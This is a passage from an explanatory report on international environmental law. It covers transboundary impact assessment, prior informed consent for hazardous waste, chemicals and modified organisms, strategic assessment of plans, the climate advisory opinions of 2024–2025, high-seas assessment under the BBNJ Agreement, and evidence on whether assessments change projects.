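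France could not block a decision alone in a vote, because it would need eleven allies if all 44 states voted. It would have a much better chance if it persuaded the EU as a whole not to support the finding. The EU revealed little about its position in June 2026. In statements that the Council of the European Union published in July, the EU and its members took note of the draft compliance decisions without mentioning France. They defended Poland, whose barrier in the Białowieża Forest the Committee had also examined, and insisted that the convention's exception for national security covers such projects. The EU is therefore willing to dispute the Committee's view publicly when a member's interests are at stake, although Poland could invoke border security and France has no comparable argument for Tricastin.

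Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан участвует в выработке международных решений в сфере экологической оценки* (2026), an account of the Kazakh delegation's work published during the meeting, mentions discussions on compliance and on a draft Geneva declaration but reports no decision on France. By then more than three years had passed since the regulator's decision on Tricastin 1. Adopting the finding on that reactor would make it binding and leave other governments little room to claim that the convention does not cover old reactors. The parties could also limit the text to one plant, as they did with Rivne in 2014, which would leave the other 31 French reactors of the same type open to dispute.

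## Where the receiving state can refuse

Governments have agreed that a state may refuse hazardous imports, though they would not accept a similar veto over their power plants. Under a procedure called prior informed consent, the exporting side describes what it wants to send, and the receiving state decides whether to let it in. Lithuania could therefore refuse a trainload of Belarusian chemical waste, even though it could not stop Belarus from building reactors near Vilnius.

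The Basel Convention of 1989 applies the procedure to hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 to a list of dangerous chemicals and pesticides, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 to living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds.

### How each procedure works

A party to the Basel Convention can ban imports of hazardous waste, and the other parties must stop their companies from exporting it there. If a state has no such ban, nobody may ship the waste until that state consents in writing to the specific import. The text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025) sets no deadline for the answer, so the shipment remains blocked for as long as the state does not reply.

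Parties also may not trade these wastes with non-parties, unless they have a separate agreement that protects the environment equally well. Without this rule, a company could avoid the procedure by shipping through a country that never joined. The convention has 191 parties, and the United States has signed but not ratified it, according to the National Law Review's *Basel Convention Parties to Review Options for Addressing Waste Textiles at OEWG-15* (2026).

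Under the Rotterdam Convention, a government decides once for each chemical, not for each shipment. A chemical normally becomes a candidate for listing when governments in two regions have banned or severely restricted it. An expert committee reviews the evidence. If the parties then agree to list the chemical, the secretariat sends every government a guidance document, and each has nine months to send a final or interim response, according to the convention's *Database of Import Responses*. A government may consent, refuse or set conditions. If it refuses, it must refuse the chemical from every source and stop production for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a local manufacturer.

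A government that does not reply gets only partial protection. Exporting states must not ship it the chemical, but *National Implementation Of The International Prior Informed Consent Procedures Concerning Hazardous Chemicals* lists three exceptions: the importing state has registered the chemical, has used or imported it before and not prohibited it, or explicitly consents. Imports of a pesticide that farmers already use will therefore probably continue. The protection begins six months after the secretariat first reports the missing reply and lasts one year.

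The Cartagena Protocol requires consent before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment, for example by planting. The importing state should acknowledge the notification within 90 days and decide within 270. It can approve the import, prohibit it, extend the period, or ask for more information, which pauses the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Convention on Biological Diversity) expressly provides that a missed deadline does not imply consent. European Union law adds a reminder and a further 60 days to respond, after which the exporter still may not treat silence as permission.

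Genetically modified maize shipped for food, animal feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure. Importing states decide under their own laws whether to accept it. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will assess the risk before the first import and decide within 270 days.

| | What the state decides on | Time to reply | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, receiving state | A shipment, or similar regular shipments over up to 12 months | No limit | No shipment |
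| Basel, transit state | The same | 60 days | No shipment, unless the state has waived written consent |
| Rotterdam | Each listed chemical | 9 months | New imports stop for a year, but established ones may continue |
| Cartagena, release into the environment | The first shipment of an organism | 270 days | No shipment, unless the state said at the start that it would not require written consent |
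| Cartagena, food, feed and processing | The first import, if a developing country has announced this procedure | 270 days | Neither consent nor refusal |

### One shipment from start to finish

Suppose a factory on an island has 200 tonnes of used solvent, and the island has no incinerator. The factory signs a contract with a disposal plant abroad, and the ship carrying the solvent will call at a port in a third country. All three states are parties to the Basel Convention.

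The island's government must first check that it may allow the export. It may allow it if the island lacks suitable disposal facilities, as it does here, or if the receiving country needs the waste as a raw material for recycling. On 1 March 2027 the government notifies the transit and receiving states in writing. The notification must explain how the shipment could affect human health and the environment. The transit state has until 30 April to reply, and it agrees. The receiving state, which has no deadline, asks for a chemical analysis in April and consents in June.

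Before the ship may leave, the receiving state must also confirm that the contract requires the plant to handle the solvent safely. The factory must arrange any insurance or guarantee that the receiving or transit state demands. When the ship sails on 1 July, a movement document goes with the drums, and everyone who takes charge of them signs it. The plant must inform the factory and the island's government when the drums arrive and again when it has destroyed the solvent. If the island is never told that the solvent was destroyed, it must ask the receiving state what happened, because the drums may have been dumped.

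Suppose the incinerator breaks down. On 10 August the receiving state tells the island and the convention's secretariat that the plant cannot dispose of the drums. Unless the states agree on another period, they have 90 days, until 8 November, to arrange safe disposal elsewhere. If nobody can, the island's government must make sure the factory takes the drums back, and the transit state may not obstruct their return.

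If customs officers open the drums and find banned pesticides instead of solvent, the convention treats the shipment as illegal traffic and shortens the period to 30 days. The factory or the island's government has to take the drums back. If the disposal plant was at fault, the receiving state must ensure that the waste is disposed of safely. Each government therefore has a reason to supervise its own companies, but only if someone inspects the shipments.

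### Why states accept a veto over exports

A veto over a domestic project lets one government block what another wants to do on its own land. Refusing a waste shipment restricts the other country much less, because the factory that produced the waste can keep operating and store the waste, treat it at home or ask a different country to take it. The receiving state therefore has little to bargain with, and an unreasonable refusal does limited damage.

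A waste exporter also knows which government to ask, because the contract names the shipment's destination. Fallout from a reactor, by contrast, could reach ten countries or none, depending on the wind. The exporter has to persuade only the one government that can refuse the shipment.

A state can refuse foreign waste mainly because someone is deliberately sending it across the border, and a state may ordinarily decide what enters its territory. The Basel Convention's preamble recognises a sovereign right to ban foreign waste. France could invoke sovereignty over its own lake in the Lake Lanoux dispute with Spain, but an exporter's government has no comparable claim because the waste will end up on another country's land.

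The argument that refusal does little harm is harder to defend for the island, which would be left with 200 tonnes of solvent that it cannot treat. The Basel Convention requires each party to have adequate disposal facilities, at home as far as possible, but a small island may never produce enough waste to justify an incinerator. At talks on the convention in June 2026, the Maldives pointed out that many small island states depend on sending their hazardous waste abroad.

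Requiring consent from transit states again gives several states a veto, and a single refusal can close a route. The exporter can look for another route, an option that a utility with a half-built reactor does not have. A transit state also faces a smaller risk than the destination, though a ship can still catch fire in its port. Basel lets a transit state refuse if it is a party, but entitles a non-party only to notification. The Cartagena Protocol, in the text published by the Biodiversity Center of Japan, exempts organisms in transit from its consent procedure but lets the transit state regulate them under its own law.

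Modified organisms create a different difficulty because they can reproduce and spread beyond the state that agreed to receive them. Suppose a country imports a modified fish, which then swims down a river into a neighbour's waters. The protocol requires the importing country's consent to the shipment, but the neighbour has no chance to refuse. It is entitled only to a warning and consultations, and only if the spread is likely to do significant harm.

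States have also decided that consent is sometimes not enough. A poor country's government may accept waste for the money, while the people near the dump bear the risk. In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention agreed to ban hazardous waste exports from OECD and EU members and Liechtenstein to all other countries, even if the receiving government consents. The ban took effect on 5 December 2019 for the states that had ratified it. It protects people whose governments would not protect them, but it also prevents a developing country with a modern treatment plant from importing waste it could handle safely.

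### Second-hand goods and false labels

The Basel Convention applies only to waste, meaning things that someone disposes of, intends to dispose of or must dispose of under national law. A working television is waste if it is going to a scrapyard, but not if it is going to a new owner. The exporter usually describes the cargo first, so a false description can deprive the receiving state of its veto.

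The parties have narrowed this gap for electronics. Ansari (2026) notes in *Solving the Wrong Problem?* that since 1 January 2025 the consent procedure has also covered electronic waste that is not hazardous. An exporter can no longer avoid the procedure by claiming that a broken computer is harmless, but can still avoid it by claiming that the computer works. Malaysia has gone further and banned all imports and transshipments of electronic waste.

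Old clothes are harder to classify, and most textile waste currently falls outside the procedure. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 June 2026* (2026), the African Group wanted to require consent for both used textiles and textile waste, because exporters send damaged and unusable clothing as second-hand goods. But Angola warned against restricting a trade that employs many people, and a Kenyan traders' association said the trade provides two million jobs in Kenya.

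Both sides have a point, since a single bale can contain both good shirts and rags. Requiring consent for all used clothing would burden honest traders, while exempting anything labelled reusable would let the rags through. Most delegates wanted to start with guidance to help officials tell used clothes from waste. This is a sensible first step, but a customs officer who has time to open only one bale in a hundred will still miss most of the rags.

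Traders increasingly ship plastics under customs codes for goods that are not waste, according to an EU statement in the Council of the European Union's *Fifteenth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Basel Convention* (2026). The statement adds that the global trade in plastic waste has not fallen significantly since 2021. Since 21 May 2026, EU law has required consent for all exports of plastic waste, and the EU has set 21 November as the date for banning such exports to countries outside the OECD's system for waste shipments. These rules do not help if the shipping documents describe the plastic as a product. MGR Online's *ครม.ทราบผลประชุม 3 อนุสัญญาสิ่งแวดล้อมโลก คุมสารเคมีอันตราย–ของเสียข้ามแดน ยกระดับมาตรฐาน* (2026) reports that Thailand plans measures against importers who bring in hazardous waste under false declarations.

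### Unanswered requests

The Basel Convention sets no deadline for a receiving state to respond, so an exporter may wait indefinitely for an answer. This protects a state that has not had time to study the file, but it also delays safe shipments to good treatment plants, and the hazardous waste may sit in a warehouse in the meantime.

Russia proposed an amendment requiring receiving states to reply within 30 days. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) advised the EU not to support it. EU and OECD countries already had a 30-day limit, and the amendment would have needed ratification by 141 of the 188 parties at the time. States had amended the main text only once before, to add the export ban, and that amendment took 24 years to enter into force.

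The parties postponed the proposal at two successive meetings. According to EU Monitor, Russia submitted a new version with a 90-day limit in October 2024, for discussion in spring 2025. Under either version, a receiving state that missed the deadline would have breached the convention, but the shipment still could not have left, because a separate paragraph requires written consent.

If silence counted as consent, the shipment could leave without a reply from the receiving state. At the June 2026 talks, Tanzania, speaking for the African Group, asked for clarity on how long an exporter must wait before a request counts as unanswered, and for guidance on when silence can amount to consent (Down To Earth, 2026). The EU supported work on unanswered requests, transit and changes of route.

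The convention already lets silence count as consent for transit. A transit state can announce that it does not require written consent, and a shipment may then pass through if the state has not replied within 60 days. Guidance could make this rule easier to use. But the convention requires written consent from the destination state, and guidance cannot override that, so the parties would have to amend it to let silence count there too. Such an amendment would also harm the countries that most need the veto, because a country whose understaffed ministry missed the deadline would have accepted the waste.

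The talks left the rule unchanged. Delegates broadly agreed to take up the options step by step, and asked a small working group to update its report for the next full meeting of the parties, in Panama from 19 to 30 April 2027. In the meantime, they could fix some simpler causes of delay. Mexico proposed an online tool for keeping officials' contact details up to date, which would help prevent notifications from going to people who have left the ministry.

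### States that cannot evaluate what they receive

A government needs experts to make good use of its veto. Before accepting the island's solvent, the receiving state should know what is in it and whether the incinerator can destroy it. According to the Basel Convention's *Call for information* (2022), the parties recognize that developing countries face growing difficulties with the procedure and need more money, technical help and training.

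All three treaties offer some assistance. The Basel secretariat can suggest consultants to examine a notification but will not pay for them. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a government that cannot evaluate a chemical may say so in its interim response and ask the secretariat for help. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government can consult a roster of experts and an online clearing-house. But a government has to know that it needs help, and a ministry with two chemists may not notice that an analysis omits a toxic ingredient.

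A state with few experts can instead refuse a whole category of imports, as Malaysia did with electronic waste. A ban takes much less work than studying each file, but the country loses material that its recyclers could have used safely. The Basel Convention adds some protection by requiring the exporting state to stop a shipment if it has reason to believe the recipient will mishandle the waste, even if the receiving state has consented.

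### Chrysotile asbestos and the consensus rule

The Rotterdam procedure applies only to chemicals on its list, and the parties can add a chemical only by consensus. In 2025 they added two insecticides, carbosulfan and certain concentrated forms of fenthion. Thailand has since decided to require a licence to import either one, and registration as well for fenthion. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026), the expert committee's next candidates were seven pesticides, including atrazine, and one group of industrial chemicals, lead chromates. The committee, which can only recommend a listing, was due to review them in Rome in September 2026.

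A few governments can block a listing even when the committee has recommended it, as they have with chrysotile, or white asbestos. Builders use chrysotile in cement roofing, and breathing its fibres can cause cancer. The parties first considered the committee's recommendation in 2006, and a few governments have blocked the listing ever since, including Russia and Kazakhstan, which mine chrysotile. They argue that workers can use it safely and that a listing would deter buyers.

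A listing would not ban chrysotile, because any government that considered it safe could consent to imports. Governments that block a listing therefore mainly keep other governments from receiving the guidance document and from having exporting states enforce their refusals. Without a listing, an importing state can still ban asbestos under its own law, but its customs officers have to catch the shipments.

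The consensus rule has a reasonable purpose, since it stops a majority from using the list against a competitor's product. The Basel Convention protects the minority without giving any single party a veto. If its parties cannot reach consensus, they can amend the lists of controlled waste by a three-quarters majority, and a party that objects can opt out. If the Rotterdam Convention had the same rule, Russia could refuse to apply a chrysotile listing to itself but could not block the listing alone. If Russia opted out, its exporters would be free to ignore the procedure, so importing states would gain the most from the change if the other producing states did not opt out.

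## Assessing plans, and harms that spread across the world

The procedure described so far begins when someone proposes a particular project, and by then the government may already have made the more important decision. If a national energy plan calls for six reactors on the country's eastern rivers, a neighbour that hears about the first of them can ask for better flood defences, but it has little hope of persuading the government to build wind farms instead. The procedure also depends on the State of origin being able to tell which States it is endangering, but greenhouse gases from one oil field mix with everyone else's and affect every country.

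### Which plans need an assessment

A strategic environmental assessment is an impact assessment of a plan, programme or policy, made before anyone proposes individual projects. De Mulder presents it as a response to experience with project assessments, which had proved useful but covered only individual projects. The Espoo Convention's members made strategic assessment binding through a separate treaty, signed in Kyiv in May 2003 and in force since July 2010.

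The United Nations' *Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment* (2003), usually called the Kyiv Protocol, covers only plans that a law or administrative rule requires. An authority must prepare or adopt the plan, or prepare it for a parliament or government to adopt. The plan must also be likely to have significant effects on the environment or health.

An assessment is then compulsory if the plan belongs to one of the listed sectors, such as energy, transport, mining or waste, and sets the framework for permits for projects on either of two lists. The first list has 17 entries, including nuclear power stations, refineries and large dams. The second has 90, including breweries and theme parks, but a project on this list counts only if national law requires an assessment of the project itself. For plans outside the listed sectors, plans for small local areas and minor changes to existing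 plans, each state decides through screening whether an assessment is necessary.

The table applies these rules to some invented documents.

| Document | Is an assessment compulsory? |
|---|---|
| An energy plan, required by statute, that names regions for new reactors | Yes |
| A minor change to that plan | Only if screening finds that significant effects are likely |
| A state budget that sets aside €20 billion for reactors | No, because financial plans are exempt |
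| A plan that serves only national defence | No |
| A speech by the prime minister promising six reactors | No, because no rule requires it |
| A bill that lifts a ban on nuclear power | No, only a weaker duty applies |

The exemption for budgets is hard to defend on environmental grounds, since a budget that allots €20 billion to reactors may settle a country's energy policy more firmly than any plan. But it keeps governments from interfering in each other's annual budgets, and many states would probably not have joined without it.

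The Protocol has an advantage over the Espoo Convention because any UN member may join it if the existing parties approve, without waiting for an amendment to take effect. The difficulty is persuading states to join. In statements published by the Council of the European Union in July 2026, the EU was still encouraging Espoo members to finish ratifying the Protocol.

### Consulting other states about a plan

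If a government thinks its plan is likely to have significant effects abroad, it must notify the affected state as early as possible before adopting the plan. It must also notify a state that is likely to be significantly affected if that state asks. Unlike a request under article 11 of the ILC articles, this request need not include documented reasons.

The notification contains the draft plan, the environmental report and a reasonable timetable for comments. The report must describe the plan's effects, including cumulative ones, and compare the plan with reasonable alternatives. If the affected state wants consultations, the two governments discuss the effects abroad and the measures to reduce them. They also agree on how to inform the affected state's public and collect its opinions. The planning government must take due account of the comments, but the affected state cannot veto the plan.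 When the planning government adopts the plan, it sends the affected state a statement explaining how it took the comments into account and why it chose this plan over the alternatives.

The order of these steps somewhat weakens the neighbour's position. The Protocol says the public must have a chance to participate "when all options are open", but the foreign government receives a complete draft and a finished report. Ministers who have already agreed on a draft may be reluctant to reopen it for a neighbour.

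From 2011 Poland consulted other states in this way on the draft of its first nuclear power programme, which proposed about 6,000 megawatts of capacity, and on the draft's environmental report. Germany and Austria were among those that took part. EU law has a very similar procedure and would have required the consultation even without the Protocol. The Polish government adopted the programme in January 2014.

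A separate cross-border assessment followed for the first plant, on the Baltic coast, and Poland granted the plant's environmental permit in September 2023. Germany and Austria were thus able to question the need for reactors twelve years before the permit, when Poland had not yet chosen a site, but they did not persuade it to give up nuclear power. Nobody can calculate where fallout would land from a reactor whose design and site are still unknown, so the second assessment was necessary despite the early consultation.

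### Policies and laws

The Kyiv Protocol requires much less for policies and legislation. Under article 13, a state "shall endeavour to ensure" that its proposals take environmental concerns into account "to the extent appropriate". The state must consider the Protocol's principles and report on how it applies the article, but it need not write an environmental report, notify its neighbours or consult them.

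The article does not give reasons for the difference, but some are easy to suggest. A policy may be only a general aim, such as cheaper electricity, with effects that nobody can predict in detail. A bill can change quickly in parliament, so an assessment of the first draft may be of little use in judging the law that passes. Governments also have a constitutional objection, because a parliament answers to its own voters and might resent having to wait for comments from abroad.

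These reasons are weaker for a law that serves as a plan. A statute that orders six reactors at named sites is as easy to assess as a programme with the same contents, and a government could choose the statute to avoid the Protocol. This might not succeed, since a court ruled that Belgium had to carry out an assessment for the Doel reactors even though it had acted through a law. But that ruling rested on EU law, and a state outside the EU could more easily argue that it did not need an assessment.

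### Why one emitter's share fails the older test

Assessing plans can involve neighbouring states earlier, but it still requires identifiable neighbours. Suppose a government wants to license an offshore field containing 500 million barrels of oil. Burning a barrel releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the field would release about 200 million tonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At that rate, the field would add about 0.00009°C.

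No country could detect that increase, let alone trace a particular flood to it. Under the ILC articles, harm must be more than detectable to count as significant, so the field seems to need no assessment. The same is true of every other field of that size, but 5,000 of them would warm the planet by nearly half a degree. If governments screen projects one by one, each can honestly conclude that it is harming nobody, even if their projects together cause that much warming.

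Consultation is also difficult when harm spreads across the world. After consulting its neighbour, the reactor's government could move the plant away from the border or change its cooling system. But an oil field causes the same warming wherever it is, and the State of origin would have to weigh the field's benefits against tiny losses in almost two hundred countries.

Three international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change between May 2024 and July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the obligations they describe may be. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) summarises the three as a single message that climate obligations are binding. The courts agree on that, but they relied on different bodies of law and dealt differently with the problem of small individual contributions.

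### The Law of the Sea Tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered first, on 21 May 2024. Its advisory opinion, requested by a commission of small island states, was unanimous, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024).

The tribunal started from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires its members to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from any source. It held that greenhouse gas emissions are such pollution because they heat the sea and make it more acidic. This reasoning avoided much of the difficulty with the oil field, because a state that has promised to control pollution from any source cannot excuse itself by saying that its own source is small.

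The tribunal applied the same reasoning to assessment. The Convention requires an assessment where planned activities may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea. The tribunal held that this requirement covers the cumulative effects of emissions, since an activity that is insignificant alone may have significant effects when combined with others. It left the content of the assessment largely to each state, as the International Court of Justice had done in *Pulp Mills*.

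Much of the opinion concerns cooperation. ITLOS (2024) quoted the IPCC's description of climate change as a collective action problem, in which no country can succeed by pursuing its own interests alone, and treated the duty to cooperate as an integral part of the duty to protect the sea. States must take a meaningful part in drawing up common rules, whether directly or through international organisations, but the Convention does not oblige them to reach agreement, and the rules need not be binding. A government that attended every meeting and rejected every proposal would be hard to find in breach of this duty, unless its conduct showed that it was not making a substantial effort.

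### The Inter-American Court

On 3 July 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the human rights treaties of the Americas, published the opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested. The court recognised a right to a healthy climate. Eye on ESG's *ICJ issues opinion on state obligations in respect of climate change* (2025) describes this right as derived from the right to a healthy environment but independent of it.

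The court's opinion is more specific about assessment than the tribunal's. If a project risks causing significant greenhouse gas emissions, its environmental impact assessment must expressly examine the possible effects on the climate system. The oil company could not meet this requirement by studying only seabirds and spills. The court had already said in a 2017 opinion that an assessment must cover the combined impact of existing and proposed projects.

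Under human rights law, a government owes duties to people, including its own population, and must regulate the companies on its territory whether or not a neighbouring state can prove a loss. The court expects each state to set its target for reducing emissions in light of its current and historical contribution, its capacity and its circumstances. A state with a small contribution therefore has to do less, but it still has duties. The court also regards cooperation as a legal duty and expects more of the states that have contributed most.

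This approach works best for people inside the country. In 2017 the court accepted that people abroad can hold a State of origin to its human rights duties if there is a causal link between events on its territory and the harm they suffered. For a farmer whose land has dried out, every emitting country is a possible defendant and each contributed a small part of the cause, so the problem of dividing responsibility among them arises again.

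### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on 23 July 2025. The opinion matters most for procedure in this area because it dealt with customary law, which also binds states that have left or never joined the climate treaties.

The Court concluded that the duty of prevention applies to the climate system. It pointed to its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had extended the duty to areas beyond national control. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, and that climate change is different because it is cumulative and global.

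The Court then applied the test to total emissions, accepting that the risk comes from their sum over time and not from any specific activity. A risk of significant harm can exist even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share of responsibility, and every state that contributes to the general risk owes the duty of prevention. The oil field would add to the significant harm that climate change is already causing, so the question is no longer whether 0.00009°C is significant by itself.

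On its own, this reasoning would require an assessment for every bus route. The Court avoided that result by allowing two kinds of assessment. A state may examine the risk from emissions through general procedures that cover many activities together, which is close to what the Kyiv Protocol does for plans. It must also assess "particularly significant proposed individual activities" using the best available science. The Court did not say how large an activity must be to qualify, and governments could easily disagree about the oil field, whose total equals about half a percent of one year's global carbon dioxide emissions.

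The Court said that an individual assessment may have to cover downstream effects. Most of the field's 200 million tonnes would come from cars and boilers burning the oil, many of them abroad, and only a small part from the platform. A study that counted only the platform would therefore greatly understate the field's emissions. An oil exporter can reasonably argue that importing countries should cut the emissions from burning the oil because they already answer for them, but this does not explain why a government should license the field without knowing the figure.

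The Court was more cautious about notification. It said that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult other states, and thought this particularly justified when an activity "significantly affects collective efforts" to protect the climate. Its example was a change of policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. Customary law may therefore require a government that decides to reopen its coal mines to notify and consult other states, although article 13 of the Kyiv Protocol requires neither for this kind of decision.

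The caution makes practical sense. If each of the UN's 193 members notified all the others of 50 projects a year, every foreign ministry would receive 9,600 notifications, or about 26 a day. Small states, which often have the most to lose from climate change, would be the least able to read them.

The Court was firmer on cooperation. States must try in good faith to find some form of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. They must also cooperate to reach concrete targets or a method for working out each state's contribution. A state that fully complies with the climate treaties has probably met most, but not necessarily all, of its customary duties.

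### Proving a breach

The Court also considered how a state could be held responsible for a harm with so many causes. It said the wrongful act is failing to take the care the law requires, not emitting gases in itself. If a government does not regulate its oil companies, it is responsible for its own failure, and nobody has to prove the companies acted on its behalf.

A state can be responsible for such a failure even if no damage results. The Court listed failure to conduct impact assessments among the possible wrongful acts. Another state could therefore complain about the lack of an assessment for the oil field without linking the field to any flood. Since all states have a common interest in protecting the atmosphere, the duty is *erga omnes*, owed to the whole international community. Even a state that has suffered no particular injury may therefore demand that the breach stop, though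 it may not claim compensation for itself.

Compensation is much harder to obtain. An injured state has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. The Court divided this into two questions: whether climate change caused the event or trend, and how far a particular state or group of states is responsible for the damage. Science can often answer the first. The Court noted, on the second, that each state's total emissions, past and present, can be calculated, and that an injured state may sue one contributor without suing them all. But that total does not show how much was wrongful. If a state caused 2% of emissions and could lawfully have caused 1.5%, it is unclear whether it should compensate for 2% of the damage, 0.5% or some other share. The Court left such questions to individual cases.

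In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Brunnée calls the opinion robust and stresses that the judges were unanimous on all its operative conclusions. The unanimity makes it hard for a government to dismiss the opinion as the view of a faction. It may also help explain why the Court left the threshold for individual assessments so vague. A state that wants to rely on the opinion in a lawsuit still needs a court whose jurisdiction the other state has accepted.

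### Assessment on the high seas

No treaty sets out a step-by-step assessment procedure for the atmosphere, but one now does for the high seas. The Agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement or High Seas Treaty) entered into force on 17 January 2026. Its drafters faced the same difficulty as courts in climate cases, because damage to the open ocean may concern every state without injuring any one in particular.

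Suppose a company wants to pump cold, nutrient-rich water up from the deep ocean to make plankton grow, using ships that fly the flag of a party to the agreement. The flag state would go through these steps:

1. Screening. It must screen the project if the effect on the sea may be "more than minor or transitory", or if the effects are unknown or poorly understood. Here the second condition is clearly met.
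2. Publication of a negative answer. If the flag state decides that no full assessment is necessary, it publishes the information behind that decision through the agreement's clearing-house, a shared online platform. Any other party then has 40 days to register its views. The flag state must consider any concerns and may change its mind.
3. Assessment. A full assessment is compulsory if the flag state has reasonable grounds for believing that the project may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea.
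4. Comments. The flag state announces the project publicly and gives all states and other interested groups an opportunity to take part. It must actively consult the states likely to be most affected, such as those with the nearest coasts, and it must deal with substantive comments.
5. Scientific review. It sends the draft report to the agreement's Scientific and Technical Body, a committee of experts that the parties elect. The committee may comment, and the flag state must consider what it says. The committee can also make recommendations on a negative screening decision if another party has raised concerns.
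6. Decision. The flag state alone decides whether the project may proceed. It may authorise the project only if it has determined that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant adverse impacts.

The second step fixes the weakness that the *Silala* judgment left in the customary rules, because it lets other states see a negative decision and the evidence for it while they can still object.

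The last step keeps the older rule that the state with jurisdiction or control decides whether an activity can go ahead. Some governments had wanted the parties to decide collectively. A state's sovereignty over its land can justify this rule for a reactor, but no state has sovereignty over the high seas, so the defence there has to be practical. A conference of more than a hundred governments might take years to decide on a research cruise, and a few of them could block it for unrelated reasons, as has happened with asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention. Still, the flag state may earn fees from the company and lie thousands of kilometres from the damage, which gives it less reason for caution than a government that builds a reactor among its own citizens.

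The agreement also leaves out an important industry, deep-sea mining. Islands Business' *High Seas Treaty exempts deep-sea mining from stricter rules* reports campaigners' fear that this could weaken protection of the seabed. Mining companies must still meet the International Seabed Authority's own assessment requirements, but a state worried about a mine has to use the Authority's procedures instead of the six steps above.

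It is too early to judge how well the procedure works. A preparatory commission began drafting the institutional rules in April 2025, and the agreement requires the first conference of the parties by 17 January 2027, one year after it entered into force. That conference has to settle how the parties choose the scientific committee's members and how the committee operates. Until then, a state that assesses a project has no elected committee to send the draft to.

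The parties must also consider carrying out strategic assessments of plans for activities on the high seas, though they are not required to do so. Such assessments would suit the pumping company's industry, since one ship might do little harm but a fleet of five hundred might change the chemistry of a whole region.

### The Institute of International Law's resolution

The ILC articles cover harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, so they do not protect the high seas or the atmosphere above them for their own sake. The Institute of International Law, a private association of leading international lawyers, proposed rules for these areas at its August 2025 meeting in Rabat. Its resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace,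 but not outer space.

Under article 5, a state must ensure that an assessment takes place before it permits an activity if there are "plausible indications" that the activity may harm these areas. The phrase comes from the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion, which the International Court of Justice had quoted a month before the Rabat meeting. It sets a lower threshold than a known risk. Suppose two laboratory studies suggest that pumping up deep water could starve nearby fish of oxygen, and three find no effect. A government could argue that it has no proof of a significant risk, but it could hardly deny a plausible indication of one, so it would have to ensure an assessment to find out which studies are right.

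If the assessment finds a risk, the state must take appropriate and timely measures to notify all other states, directly or through international organisations, and make the information available to the public as far as possible. It must also consult in good faith about preventing the harm. These duties also apply to existing activities if the state later becomes aware of a risk. Any state may invoke a breach, even if it has not suffered harm.

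The resolution does not bind states. It partly restates the law and partly tries to develop it, and its duty to notify every state goes further than the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change. Brunnée, one of the scholars who welcome that opinion, was also one of the resolution's two rapporteurs, so the resolution is not wholly independent support for their views.

The text has no equivalent of the six-month standstill in the ILC articles. It does not specify how long a state should wait after notifying the whole world, or what it should do if many governments reply and disagree. The BBNJ Agreement allows 40 days for objecting to a screening decision, so a fixed period is possible even when any party may respond.

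## Whether the procedures change what is built

International law allows a government to assess a project, warn its neighbours, wait, consult them in good faith and then build exactly what it first planned. Compliance with the procedures therefore does not show that they protect anyone. To protect neighbours, the procedures would have to change some projects, for instance by leading the State of origin to cancel a plant, move it, add a safeguard or let the neighbour help monitor it. They can also delay a project, but delay helps the neighbour only if someone uses the time to improve the design or prepare for an accident.

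### Why effects are hard to prove

It is hard to tell whether consultation changes what is built, because nobody can observe what the government would have licensed without it. If a downstream state asks for a higher flood wall around a reactor and the utility builds one, that state will credit the consultation. But the utility's engineers may have intended to raise the wall anyway, or may have drawn it low in the first plans so that they had something to concede.

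The well-known cases are also unusual because they went to court after talks failed. When two officials agree by telephone to move a waste store, they leave little record. Court cases therefore probably make the procedures look less effective than they are. Some developers may also drop a dangerous plan because they would have to defend it in public, and a survey of completed assessments would miss those plans.

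An assessment that leaves a project unchanged has not necessarily failed, since the project may be harmless to the neighbouring state.

### What surveys of assessments have found

The best figures come from studies of domestic assessments, mostly in Europe in the 1990s. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) collected a dozen of them. In Britain, developers modified their projects in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. But in a study of 40 British planning decisions, only one planning officer thought the decision would have gone the other way without the assessment, and nearly half thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision. In a survey of 14 jurisdictions, six reported rejecting no projects after assessment, and the other eight had rejected at most a fifth.

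The pattern is similar in Denmark. *EIA as Regulation* (Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen, 2005) found that developers changed about half of the projects in its sample before applying for permission, and that more than 90% changed during the formal assessment. Most of the changes were minor.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers measure the effect. A Dutch government study used three methods to judge whether the same ten assessments had affected the authorities' decisions. It found an effect in two cases when it used the project documents alone, in four when it also reconstructed what had happened, and in six when it relied on the views of the people involved. An international survey of 324 people also relied on opinion. More than half the respondents said that assessment "always" or "often" prevents damage that would otherwise occur, but 170 of them belonged to the profession's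 own association.

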